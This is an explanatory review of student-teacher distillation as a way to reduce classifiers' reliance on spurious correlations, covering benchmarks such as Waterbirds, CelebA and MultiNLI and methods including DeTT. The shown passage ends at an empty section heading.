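# Student-teacher training for removing spurious correlations from learned models

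## What is a spurious correlation, and what can a teacher add?

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct label that holds in a model's training data but isn't part of the task, so it may not hold in other data. Machine-learning models readily learn such links. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions two from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: most of its "butterfly" images also contain flowers, and most of its "tench" images show someone holding the fish. The paper also cites networks that were meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

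A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a model relies on. A core feature is one that determines the label, such as the fish itself. Student-teacher training is one family of methods for getting a model to rely on the core feature instead of the shortcut. The student is the model being trained, and the teacher is the model, person or program that supplies the training signal.

Scale alone doesn't remove the problem. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points to large pathology models that encode differences in hospital scanners and laboratory procedures, which seriously reduces their diagnostic accuracy.

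### A thousand bird photographs

Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the training data consists of 1,000 photographs:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475 | 25 |
| Landbird | 25 | 475 |

Each cell is a group, meaning all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature (here, the background). The background predicts the right label in 950 photographs, called aligned examples, and the wrong label in the other 50, called conflicting examples.

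Now take a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It gets all 950 aligned photographs right and all 50 conflicting ones wrong, for an average accuracy of 95%. Its accuracy by group is 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%. Worst-group accuracy, the standard measure in this field, is the lowest of the four:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

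The background rule's worst-group accuracy is 0%. A rule that looks only at the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group would score 90% on both worst-group and average accuracy. The background rule still has the higher average accuracy, because it classifies 50 more photographs correctly. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss on the training data with no correction for shortcuts.

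Real networks usually fall somewhere in between. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds with the same 95-to-5 split and trained a standard image network on it until the network classified every training image correctly. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group, which suggests that it had memorized the rare training photographs one by one without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

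### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Deleting the 50 conflicting photographs makes the correlation perfect. The background rule and a flawless bird rule then both score 100% on the remaining photographs. Adding more photographs from the same source or weighting some more heavily won't separate the two rules, because both are right on every photograph. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias, which tends to favour the simpler feature.

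Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images they call Dominoes. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to tell apart, and the bottom half shows something harder, such as a car or a truck. The bottom half is the core feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. On versions of Waterbirds, ordinary training gave the following:

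| Share of training images whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% |
| 95% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 38.4% |

The 38.4% is better than the 0% on Dominoes, but the bird network started from weights trained on ImageNet, so it had already been trained on images outside the bird data.

In the same experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, and the network from the 100% row reached a worst-group accuracy of 94%. It could recognise the birds almost as well as a network trained without any spurious correlation, but nothing in its training had favoured the bird over the background when both were present. So a network can lack just one fact about the task, that the label depends on the bird, not the background. 950 aligned photographs don't contain that fact, so more training on them can't supply it.

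With the 50 conflicting photographs back in, the data contains some evidence, but it's ambiguous. A learner that relies on the background can't distinguish a landbird on water from a waterbird mislabeled as a landbird. Wrong labels do occur, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes tests on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Because of this ambiguity, someone still has to decide that these 50 examples deserve attention.

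### How distillation passes information on

Distillation means training a student to match a teacher's outputs or internal representations. It began as a way for Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, to transfer what a large network, or an average of several networks, had learned into one small enough to deploy. They observed that training should reward good generalisation to new data, but that information about the right way to generalise is usually unavailable. A student can get this information from a good teacher by copying the way the teacher generalises.

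The vehicle is the soft label, the teacher's probabilities over all the classes, which replaces a single correct answer. Their example is a photograph of a BMW. A good network gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still many times the probability it gives "carrot", and those ratios hold information about what resembles what. The trouble is that such small numbers barely affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a temperature, $T$. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ (a logit) for each class $i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

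$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Scores of 4 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird" become probabilities of 98% and 2% at the normal temperature, $T=1$, and 73% and 27% at $T=4$. The higher temperature keeps the ranking the same but gives the smaller probability some influence.

The student's loss is a weighted average of two terms. Hinton and colleagues describe it in words; in symbols it comes to

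$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},\,q^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $H$ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the target. The teacher's softened probabilities are $p^{(T)}$, the student's are $q^{(T)}$, and $y$ is the correct label. The left-hand term moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's, and the right-hand term moves them towards the label at normal temperature. The mixing weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the true labels. Raising the temperature scales the gradients of the soft-label term by $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the balance from changing with the temperature.

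On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student, which had never seen a 3, made 133 errors on the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias term for "3" (its overall tendency to give that answer) was much too low. After they corrected that term, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. The teacher had seen threes, and its soft labels on the other digits gave the student enough information to recognize them.

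Despite that result, a teacher that can tell birds from backgrounds may not pass this knowledge on to its student. Given a photograph of a duck on a lake, a teacher that relies on the bird and one that relies on the water can both assign "waterbird" a probability of 98%. On such aligned photographs, where the bird and background match, the two teachers' probabilities differ only slightly, if at all. They clearly disagree only when the bird and background conflict, as with a duck in a meadow. The images used for distillation therefore matter as well as the teacher's quality. *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023) found that plain distillation on biased data often produces a biased student even when the teacher is robust, meaning trained not to rely on the shortcut.

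The alternative to matching outputs is matching internal features. A classification network splits into a feature extractor $\phi$, which turns an image into a long list of numbers, and a last layer, which turns the list into class scores. Feature matching penalises the squared distance between the two lists:

$$\min_{\phi_S}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \phi_S(x) - \phi_T(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The subscripts stand for student and teacher. If the student's feature list is shorter than the teacher's, a small trainable layer called a projector expands it to the same length. With two classes, output matching gives the student only one independent number per image, because the two probabilities sum to one. Feature matching gives it hundreds or thousands, but some of the extra information is unwanted. The grey-background experiment suggests that a network's features describe both the bird and the scenery,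 so a student that copies them also copies the information about the scenery.

### Where a teacher's extra information comes from

None of this adds knowledge about the task. If the teacher learned from the same 950 aligned photographs by the same procedure, it has no better basis than the student for relying on the bird. A useful teacher must have something the student lacks, and the methods differ mainly in what that is.

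The most direct thing a teacher can add is information from cleaner data, in which the spurious feature is absent or doesn't predict the label, such as photos of birds on grey backgrounds or an even mix of backgrounds. This data may be enough to produce a teacher even if there is too little of it to train the final model, or if privacy rules keep it from whoever trains the student. The teacher can also be given an extra input that the student won't have when it is deployed, such as an outline marking which pixels belong to the bird.

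A teacher can also judge altered examples. In the method of Bender and colleagues, a generative model creates a counterfactual image by editing a photograph just enough to change the student's prediction. Suppose the edit turns the lake under a duck into grass and the student's answer changes to "landbird". The teacher compares the two pictures, sees the same duck in both, and keeps the label "waterbird". The method then adds the edited picture to the training data, which lacked conflicting examples of this kind. The teacher can be a person who knows birds but not data science, a model trained on clean data, or a program that checks the change against an outline of the object.

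Less obviously, a bad model can be informative. A bias-only model is one that its makers deliberately build or train to rely on the shortcut, so that its failures reveal the conflicting examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe an earlier method of this type, Learning from Failure, which trains two models side by side. The biased one uses a loss that emphasises whatever it already finds easy. The main one then weights each example by

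$$W = \frac{\log f_B}{\log f_B + \log f_D}$$

where $f_B$ and $f_D$ are the probabilities that the biased and the main model give to the correct label. Say the main model is at 50% on two photographs. If the biased model gives the right answer 99% on the aligned one and 5% on the conflicting one, the weights come out at about 0.01 and 0.81. The outside information in this case is an assumption, namely that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Where the assumption is wrong the weights are wrong too, and where the correlation is perfect there are no conflicting examples to find.

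Finally, a model can act as its own teacher by answering a neutral version of the input. For example, if a language model tends to agree with a user's mistaken guess, it can first answer the question with the guess removed, then be trained to give the same answer with the guess included. This doesn't require a second model, but someone has to know which part of the input to remove, and the answer to the neutral version has to be good enough to train on.

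### The usual test sets

Three datasets appear often in this research. One is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto land and water scenes from another. Its 4,795 training images fall into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four sizes but give landbirds on water as the smallest group. The figures here follow Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset.) In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Papers then report an average accuracy that weights the groups by their training proportions, so a model that relies on the background can still have a high average accuracy.

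CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person's hair is blond. The spurious feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, a little under 1%. Being male nearly guarantees that the label is "not blond", but being female does not make "blond" the more likely label, because women without blond hair outnumber blond women by about three to one.

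In MultiNLI, a language task, the model decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words like "never" and "nothing", so negation became a shortcut for predicting "contradiction". Sagawa and colleagues divide their 206,175 training pairs into six groups by label and the presence of negation. The smallest group, entailment with negation, has 1,521 pairs.

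Researchers also test MultiNLI models on HANS, an evaluation set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It targets different shortcuts, in which a model predicts "entailment" whenever the second sentence reuses words, a run of words or a complete phrase from the first. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" contains every word of "the lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't entail it. According to *SesameBERT* (2019), HANS has two labels because it merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment". Its 30,000 pairs are split evenly between the labels, so guessing scores about 50%. In *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser* (2019), four models trained on MultiNLI scored about 50% overall and close to 0% on the non-entailment pairs. Because HANS and the negation groups test different shortcuts, a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on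 the other.

Waterbirds in particular is a narrow test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests methods after a moderate change in which species make up the minority group. Most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. PDE fell by about 34.7%, though it had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data. The shift was chosen for a paper that proposes a rival method, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Still, the smallest group has only 56 training images, so methods tuned to that group probably depend on which birds happen to be in it.

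### Remedies without a teacher

Any teacher must be judged against three simpler remedies. GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss on the group where it is currently highest, and needs a group label for every training example. Just Train Twice trains an ordinary model briefly, then trains a new model with extra copies of the training examples the first one got wrong. Last-layer retraining, from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps an ordinary network's feature extractor and fits a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

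| Worst-group accuracy | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Tuning only | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Tuning only | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| GroupDRO | Training and tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Fitting the last layer and tuning | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The top three rows come from Liu and colleagues and the bottom one from Kirichenko and colleagues, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The baseline varies far more than that, and almost any remedy can look good against a weak one. For ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracies from 6.7% to 63.7%, depending on how long they trained the network and how strongly they restrained it from fitting its training data. Kirichenko and colleagues get 74.9% in their own comparison.

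The methods marked "tuning only" still get a good deal of help from group labels. Tuning means choosing settings, such as the length of training, by checking accuracy on a separate validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy, without using group labels, Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell from 78.0% to 44.1% on Waterbirds. Labels for about 119 validation images were enough to keep Just Train Twice at 86.9%, but somebody had to know what the shortcut was to write them. Kirichenko and colleagues remark that virtually every method in this literature depends on group labels for tuning, including those that train without them. Validation data also often comes from the same pool as the training data and, as Bender and colleagues point out, can contain the same shortcut. A high validation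 score is then a poor guide to how the model will do when the correlation no longer holds.

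## Does a student inherit a robust teacher's robustness?

A student usually inherits only part of its teacher's robustness. Small students tend to rely on spurious correlations more than the large, robust teacher they learned from. Much of this difference seems to come from their size, because small models trained without a teacher do about as badly. This matters in practice because people who have used time and group labels to make a large network robust would like the small version to be robust too.

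### How little the outputs reveal

Take the 1,000 bird photographs again, with a robust teacher and a student that has so far learned only to detect the background. They mostly agree on the 950 aligned photographs, but on a conflicting one, such as a duck in a meadow, the teacher gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.2. The usual measure of this mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

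$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's probabilities and $q$ the student's. It differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that the student can't affect, so training on either has the same effect. For the duck it comes to

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.15\ \text{nats}$$

A student that ignores the birds has an average distillation loss of 1.15 nats on the 50 conflicting photographs (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). If the aligned photographs contribute nothing, its average loss over all 1,000 photographs is 50 × 1.15 / 1,000, or about 0.06 nats. That is close to a perfect score, and the score would be perfect without the conflicting photographs.

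Training for long enough can still remove the last 0.06, but the student may do this by memorising 50 photographs, as Sagawa and colleagues' network seems to have done. The teacher also adds little to the label on those photographs, because the correct label pulls the student's 0.2 towards 1 and the teacher pulls it slightly less strongly in the same direction, towards 0.9.

The weak point of this argument is the assumption that aligned photographs contribute nothing. A teacher that relies on the bird will be less confident about a duck half hidden by reeds, so its confidence carries information about the bird. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every aligned photograph and the student gives it 0.98. Each photograph then adds about 0.08 nats, and together they outweigh the conflicting ones. But the student can remove this uniform difference by being less confident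 whenever it detects water. Aligned photographs only train the student to use the bird if the teacher's confidence varies with the bird, and a very accurate teacher may be close to certain on nearly every picture.

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested almost exactly this case. They took three networks trained on ImageNet and distilled each into a smaller one that only had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird. In a corner of the training images they pasted a handwritten digit, with a different digit for each kind of bird. On the test images they chose the digits at random. The teachers had learned from ordinary photographs, so they had no reason to use the digits, and they stayed accurate. The students matched only the teachers' outputs:

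| Teacher and student | Teacher, digits on all images | Student, no digits | Student, digits on half | Student, digits on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 97.2% | 90.8% | 83.9% | 45.6% |
| WideResNet101 to a network for mobile phones | 98.4% | 90.0% | 62.7% | 32.0% |
| Vision transformer to a compact one | 99.6% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 24.0% |

Guessing would score 20%. The training data in the right-hand column contains no conflicting examples, so only the teacher's confidence on aligned images could have steered the student towards the birds, and it clearly wasn't enough. When Chormai and colleagues covered or replaced one image patch at a time, they found that the students' predictions depended mainly on the corner with the digit.

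If anything, these numbers overstate how well the students did, because the training settings were chosen using validation images whose digits were random. However, the shortcut is artificial, and without an undistilled student for comparison, the experiment can't show whether the soft labels helped a little or not at all. Lee and Lee report a similar collapse on MultiNLI under plain distillation, which they address by putting the teacher's last layer into the student.

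### Students that don't match their teachers

Students can also fail to match their teachers for reasons other than missing information. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a student agrees with its teacher, called fidelity, separately from the student's accuracy. The experiments mostly used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with no deliberate shortcut. A student with the same architecture as its teacher could in principle copy it perfectly, but such students agreed with the teacher on fewer than 80% of new images, even when synthetic images were added to the distillation data. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many ways of varying the training images. Students of an entirely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much as its own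 students did.

Stanton and colleagues mainly blame optimisation for the student's failure to match its teacher, meaning that training doesn't find the solution even though one exists. In one test, a 20-layer student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and 83% after 5,000. Extra images make it easier to infer what the teacher would do on other images, but they also make the matching problem harder to solve.

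A poor match between student and teacher can be harmless or even useful. Some of the students were more accurate than their teachers, which a perfect copy couldn't be. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) links these mismatches to an exaggerated form of gradient descent's bias, and concludes that they can help as long as they aren't arbitrary. A student can also pick up some of a teacher's weaknesses without becoming more accurate. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), distilled students that were no more accurate than a student trained alone were still more easily fooled by images altered to fool the teacher.

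### Students that exaggerate their teachers' errors

A robust teacher still makes mistakes, and they tend to fall in the rare groups. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found that distillation can make such mistakes worse. They compared students taught by a teacher with the same models trained on labels alone:

| Data and model | Change in average accuracy | Change where the model does badly |
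|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 34-layer network taught by one of the same size | +0.4 points | -2.6 (ten worst classes) |
| UCI Adult, which asks whether a person earns over $50,000, with random forests | +3.1 points | -5.9 (Asian men), -2.4 (Black women) |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.9 points | +3.3 (worst class) |
| CIFAR-100 with some classes made rare | +2.2 points | -1.5 (worst class) |

The common factor seems to be a teacher that is both wrong and confident. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the classes of the altered CIFAR-100 into ten bands by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the bands, the teacher on average gave a wrong class more probability than the right one, and the students were generally even less accurate than the teacher. Rare classes alone don't explain the harm, since there was none on a version of the ten-class CIFAR-10 that also had rare classes.

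Their remedy is to rely less on the teacher for classes it predicts badly. They replace the single mixing weight $\alpha$ in the distillation loss with one weight per class, based on how far the teacher's probability for the right class exceeds its average probability for the others on held-out data. If the difference is negative, the weight is zero and the student learns that class from labels alone. On the altered CIFAR-100, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 2.3% with labels alone, 0.9% with plain distillation and 4.2% with the adjusted weights. Using the same idea to counter a shortcut would require one weight per group, and therefore group labels.

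Other evidence is mixed. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that harmful transfer outweighs helpful transfer, and that on ImageNet a higher temperature reduced the harm but did not remove the imbalance. *What's Left After Distillation?* (2024) found that distilled students treated demographic groups more fairly than undistilled ones did, and that raising the temperature increased this benefit until the temperature became extreme. The losses that Lukasik and colleagues found for Asian men and Black women are therefore not a general rule. Researchers have also tried to limit a teacher's influence by filtering out its less confident answers or adding noise, but *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that the student's objective is still to imitate the teacher.

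### Robust teachers and smaller students

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, tested inherited robustness much more widely. They used each debiasing method, meaning a training method intended to reduce reliance on shortcuts, to train a large teacher, a small model without a teacher, and a small model that also had to match the large teacher's outputs (the distilled student). Comparing the distilled student with the teacher measures how much robustness survives, and comparing it with the small model trained without a teacher measures what the teacher contributed.

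They did this with two families of language model (BERT and T5) and two of image model (ResNet and ViT), each in five sizes. The BERT models range from 2 to 24 layers. The image datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA. The language datasets were MultiNLI, with HANS as the hard test, and QQP, in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The hard test for QQP was PAWS, which contains sentence pairs with scrambled words, so shared words don't reliably indicate the same meaning. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

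Besides ordinary training, the study covers eight debiasing methods. Several text methods use a product of experts, which combines the main model's predictions with those of a bias-only model during training, so that the main model learns little from examples the shortcut is enough to solve. Another text method is meant to separate robust from spurious information in the model's sentence representations. The three image methods are last-layer retraining, a modified loss that makes the model rely less on shortcuts, and a scheme that samples training examples unevenly according to how a biased model responds to them.

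Cheng and colleagues report in-domain performance, on test data like the training data, and out-of-domain performance, which means HANS or PAWS for text and the worst group for images. The difference between the two is the spurious gap:

$$\text{spurious gap}=\text{in-domain performance}-\text{out-of-domain performance}$$

Teachers outperformed their distilled students by an average of 5.1 points in-domain and 7.3 points out-of-domain. The difference shrank as teacher and student became closer in size. Larger teachers did not reliably produce better students. With ordinary training and the smallest students, moving from a medium teacher to the next size up raised the spurious gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a small student may be unable to learn to imitate a much larger teacher, and that training on debiasing and distillation objectives at once may trap the student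 in a poor solution.

### Is distillation to blame, or size?

In the teacher-student comparison, the student is always the smaller model, so some of those 7.3 points would presumably be there without distillation. Comparing small models trained with and without a teacher avoids this problem, and the differences are much smaller, at 1.4 points in-domain and 0.7 out-of-domain. Distilled students did a little better on ordinary test data and about the same on the hard tests, which widened their spurious gap. They also tended to be more confident, which Cheng and colleagues suspect contributes to the problem on out-of-domain data.

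The effect of having a teacher differed between text and images, which the averages don't show. On the text datasets, a teacher changed out-of-domain performance by no more than about a point in either direction. On the image datasets, it sometimes lowered performance substantially. The smallest image models scored 7.5 points higher on the worst group without a teacher than with the second-largest teacher, but only 1.9 points higher than with the largest.

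*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) also suggests that a student's size affects its reliance on shortcuts. The models identified which web service a stream of encrypted internet traffic belonged to. Abbasi planted an artificial clue to the correct class in the training data, set to the right value 90% of the time and at random otherwise. Abbasi measured reliance on this shortcut as the difference in F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) between data where the clue is right and data where it is wrong. Reliance was 0.103 for the teacher, 0.185 for a far smaller student trained alone and 0.196 for the same student trained with distillation. When the clue was always right in training, the distilled student relied on it less than the undistilled one (0.870 against 0.945).

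Abbasi preregistered the prediction that distillation would increase reliance on the shortcut, but the data didn't support it. The teacher had learned from the same shortcut, so it wasn't robust. The experiment therefore shows how shrinking a model can affect its reliance on a shortcut, but not whether a robust teacher would have protected the student.

Together, the two studies suggest that plain distillation mostly fails to pass on robustness, but destroys less of it than the comparison with teachers implies. This conclusion is weaker than the October 2025 claim by Cheng and colleagues that distillation undermines debiasing overall. It is closer to the abstract of an earlier version of *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, where they wrote that robustness transfers well between models of similar size and that distillation "may amplify" reliance on spurious features.

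### Where teacher and student part ways

Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations layer by layer, using a standard similarity measure called centred kernel alignment. On in-domain data, the student's early, middle and late layers resembled the teacher's corresponding layers. On out-of-domain data, the early layers still did, but the middle and late layers were less similar. This fits the argument about aligned examples, since the two networks are similar on the kind of data that dominated the distillation and differ more on data where the shortcut fails.

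Cheng and colleagues then estimated each component's causal effect on the output to find circuits, the sets of components inside a network that jointly produce an answer. In teachers, the attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input) had a moderate positive effect. In distilled students the effect was negative, which they attribute to distillation. But they also report negative effects for attention heads in small models trained without a teacher, so the reversal may be another result of size. A clearer difference between the two kinds of small model was that the distilled ones relied more on their MLP layers, which process each position separately. Training a student to match the teacher's final outputs may not pass on what the teacher's attention heads do.

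On the hard text tests, some students were right on examples that their teachers got wrong. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that students may acquire robustness their teachers lack, and later work has given this idea some theoretical basis. But two imperfect models will nearly always make some different mistakes, so a few such examples don't show that the student is more robust overall.

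### Three repairs

Cheng and colleagues tried three changes to plain distillation. The table gives the average differences they report, in percentage points, where smaller is better:

| | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Spurious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher against distilled student** | | | |
| Plain distillation | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Better data | 2.3 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Stepwise distillation | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.9 |
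| Starting from the teacher's weights | 4.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |
| **Undistilled against distilled student** | | | |
| Plain distillation | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Stepwise distillation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Starting from the teacher's weights | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The spurious-gap column is reproduced as printed, but it is inconsistent with the other two columns. If teachers lead by 5.1 points in-domain and 7.3 out-of-domain, their spurious gap should be 2.2 points smaller than the students', but the printed difference is 12.7. Averaging the absolute differences over the same runs could give at most 12.4. The ranking of the repairs is more trustworthy than the size of their gains, because the order is the same in every column of the upper half.

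Better data helped most. The image training sets had equal numbers from each group, and the text dataset was generated and then filtered to weaken spurious correlations. The bird example shows why this should work. With equal groups, half of the photographs are conflicting, which raises the average mismatch between the robust teacher and the background-reliant student from about 0.06 to 0.57 nats. But Cheng and colleagues trained both the teacher and the student on the better data, and they remark that cleaner data benefits any training method, so the gain is not evidence that the teacher is needed.

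Stepwise distillation reduces the model's size in stages, with each student becoming the teacher of the next. It follows from the finding that models of similar size learn better from each other. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) tried a sequence of distillation steps to help students that gain little accuracy from their teachers, and found that it didn't work, but that stopping the teacher's training early did. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the older paper studied ordinary accuracy rather than robustness, but the earlier failure is a reason to replicate the stepwise result.

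Starting the student from the teacher's weights helped least. A smaller student can't take all of them, so Cheng and colleagues copied the teacher's first few layers. They cite Stanton and colleagues in support, but those results depend on which weights the student receives. Giving a same-sized student the weights the teacher had before training made its internal representations slightly more similar to the teacher's and left agreement on test images at 77%. Starting the student from a mix of 37.5% trained teacher weights and 62.5% random ones brought agreement on the training images to nearly 100%, but with only 25% teacher weights, the student still ended up in a different, worse solution. A student given only a few early layers may start too far from the teacher's solution.

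Cheng and colleagues mainly studied output matching and always used a single teacher, so their results leave open whether matching internal features or learning from several teachers would preserve more of the robustness.

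## How can robustness be passed on more faithfully?

Cheng and colleagues' three repairs all kept the teacher's final outputs as the training signal. Other methods change that signal, either by giving the student more to match than one probability per photograph or by giving more weight to the rare conflicting photographs.

### Transplanting the last layer

Lee and Lee do both in a method called DeTT, for "debiasing by teacher transplanting". It builds on Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that retraining the last layer can be enough to make an ordinary network robust. If that layer matters so much, the student could simply have the teacher's. The method has four steps:

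1. As in Just Train Twice, train a separate model briefly and record which training examples it gets wrong.
2. Copy the teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it, so that training can't change it.
3. If the student's feature list is too short for that layer, add a projector.
4. Train the rest of the student to match the teacher's features, with extra weight on the recorded examples.

The student's loss is

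$$L=\sum_i w_i\,\big\lVert \Pi(\phi_S(x_i))-\phi_T(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\Pi$ is the projector. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for most examples and 5, 20 or 50 for the ones the separate model got wrong. The correct labels play no part after the first step.

Lee and Lee trained large teachers with GroupDRO and distilled them into smaller students. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the model decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group. They also tested SimKD, an older method that copies the last layer and matches features without the extra weights.

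| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8% | 90.7% | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| Small model, ordinary training | 33.8% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 14.1% |
| Small model, GroupDRO | 81.1% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 47.5% |
| Student, half soft and half true labels | 67.9% | 62.0% | 69.1% | 46.2% |
| Student, soft labels only | 84.9% | 84.4% | 74.0% | 51.0% |
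| Student, SimKD | 71.4% | 89.0% | 74.0% | 64.1% |
| Student, DeTT | 87.5% | 89.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |

On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% in the teacher to 46.2% in the student under plain distillation, and this result motivated the method. Some of that fall has little to do with shortcuts, because the student was poor at the task in general. Average accuracy also fell, from 80.3% to 57.5%, and the same small model reached only 50.7% with ordinary training. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is a better measure of the lost robustness, and it widened from 1.5 to 11.3 points.

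Plain distillation also improved by 17 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA when Lee and Lee dropped the true labels. This may be because training on true labels pushes the student toward near certainty on every aligned photograph, which it can reach by using the background, whereas a teacher's confidence may vary with the bird. So soft labels can pass on a good deal of robustness, at least when the training data includes some conflicting examples.

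### What the extra weights repair

DeTT scores 16.1 points higher than SimKD on Waterbirds, and Lee and Lee attribute that gain to the extra weights. But SimKD scores 13.5 points below soft labels alone there. When they added the extra weights to soft labels instead, with no copied layer, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, only 1.2 points below DeTT. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points over three runs. On CelebA, the same comparison gives 89.1% and 89.5%. Most of DeTT's benefit on the two image datasets therefore seems to be available without the copied layer. Feature matching has a clearer advantage on MultiNLI, where SimKD beats soft labels by 13 points before any extra weighting.

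Feature matching can do harm because it penalises errors that don't matter as heavily as errors that do. Suppose the student's features miss the teacher's by a vector $e$. With two classes, the answer depends only on the difference between the class scores, and the error changes that difference by

$$(w_1-w_2)\cdot e$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. Only one direction affects the answer, out of hundreds or thousands. A small student can therefore have a low matching loss because it reproduces the scenery well, while its features are wrong in the direction that separates ducks from sparrows. Conflicting photographs are where such an error is most likely to change the answer, so extra weight on them helps.

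The right amount of extra weight depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 76.6% with a weight of 5, 84.7% with 20 and 87.5% with 50, the largest value tried. On CelebA, weights of 5 and 20 did slightly worse than no extra weight. Choosing the value still requires some validation examples with group labels.

Lee and Lee also tried a variant that needs no such labels. The teacher's last layer already maps features to classes, so the student only has to learn the features, and it can learn those from unlabelled photographs of other things. They used ImageNet, assuming that its backgrounds are less closely tied to the two kinds of bird. Worst-group accuracy was 82.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on CelebA. Soft labels on the biased data gave higher accuracy on both, but the ImageNet student's only information about the shortcut came from the teacher.

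### Matching responses to changes

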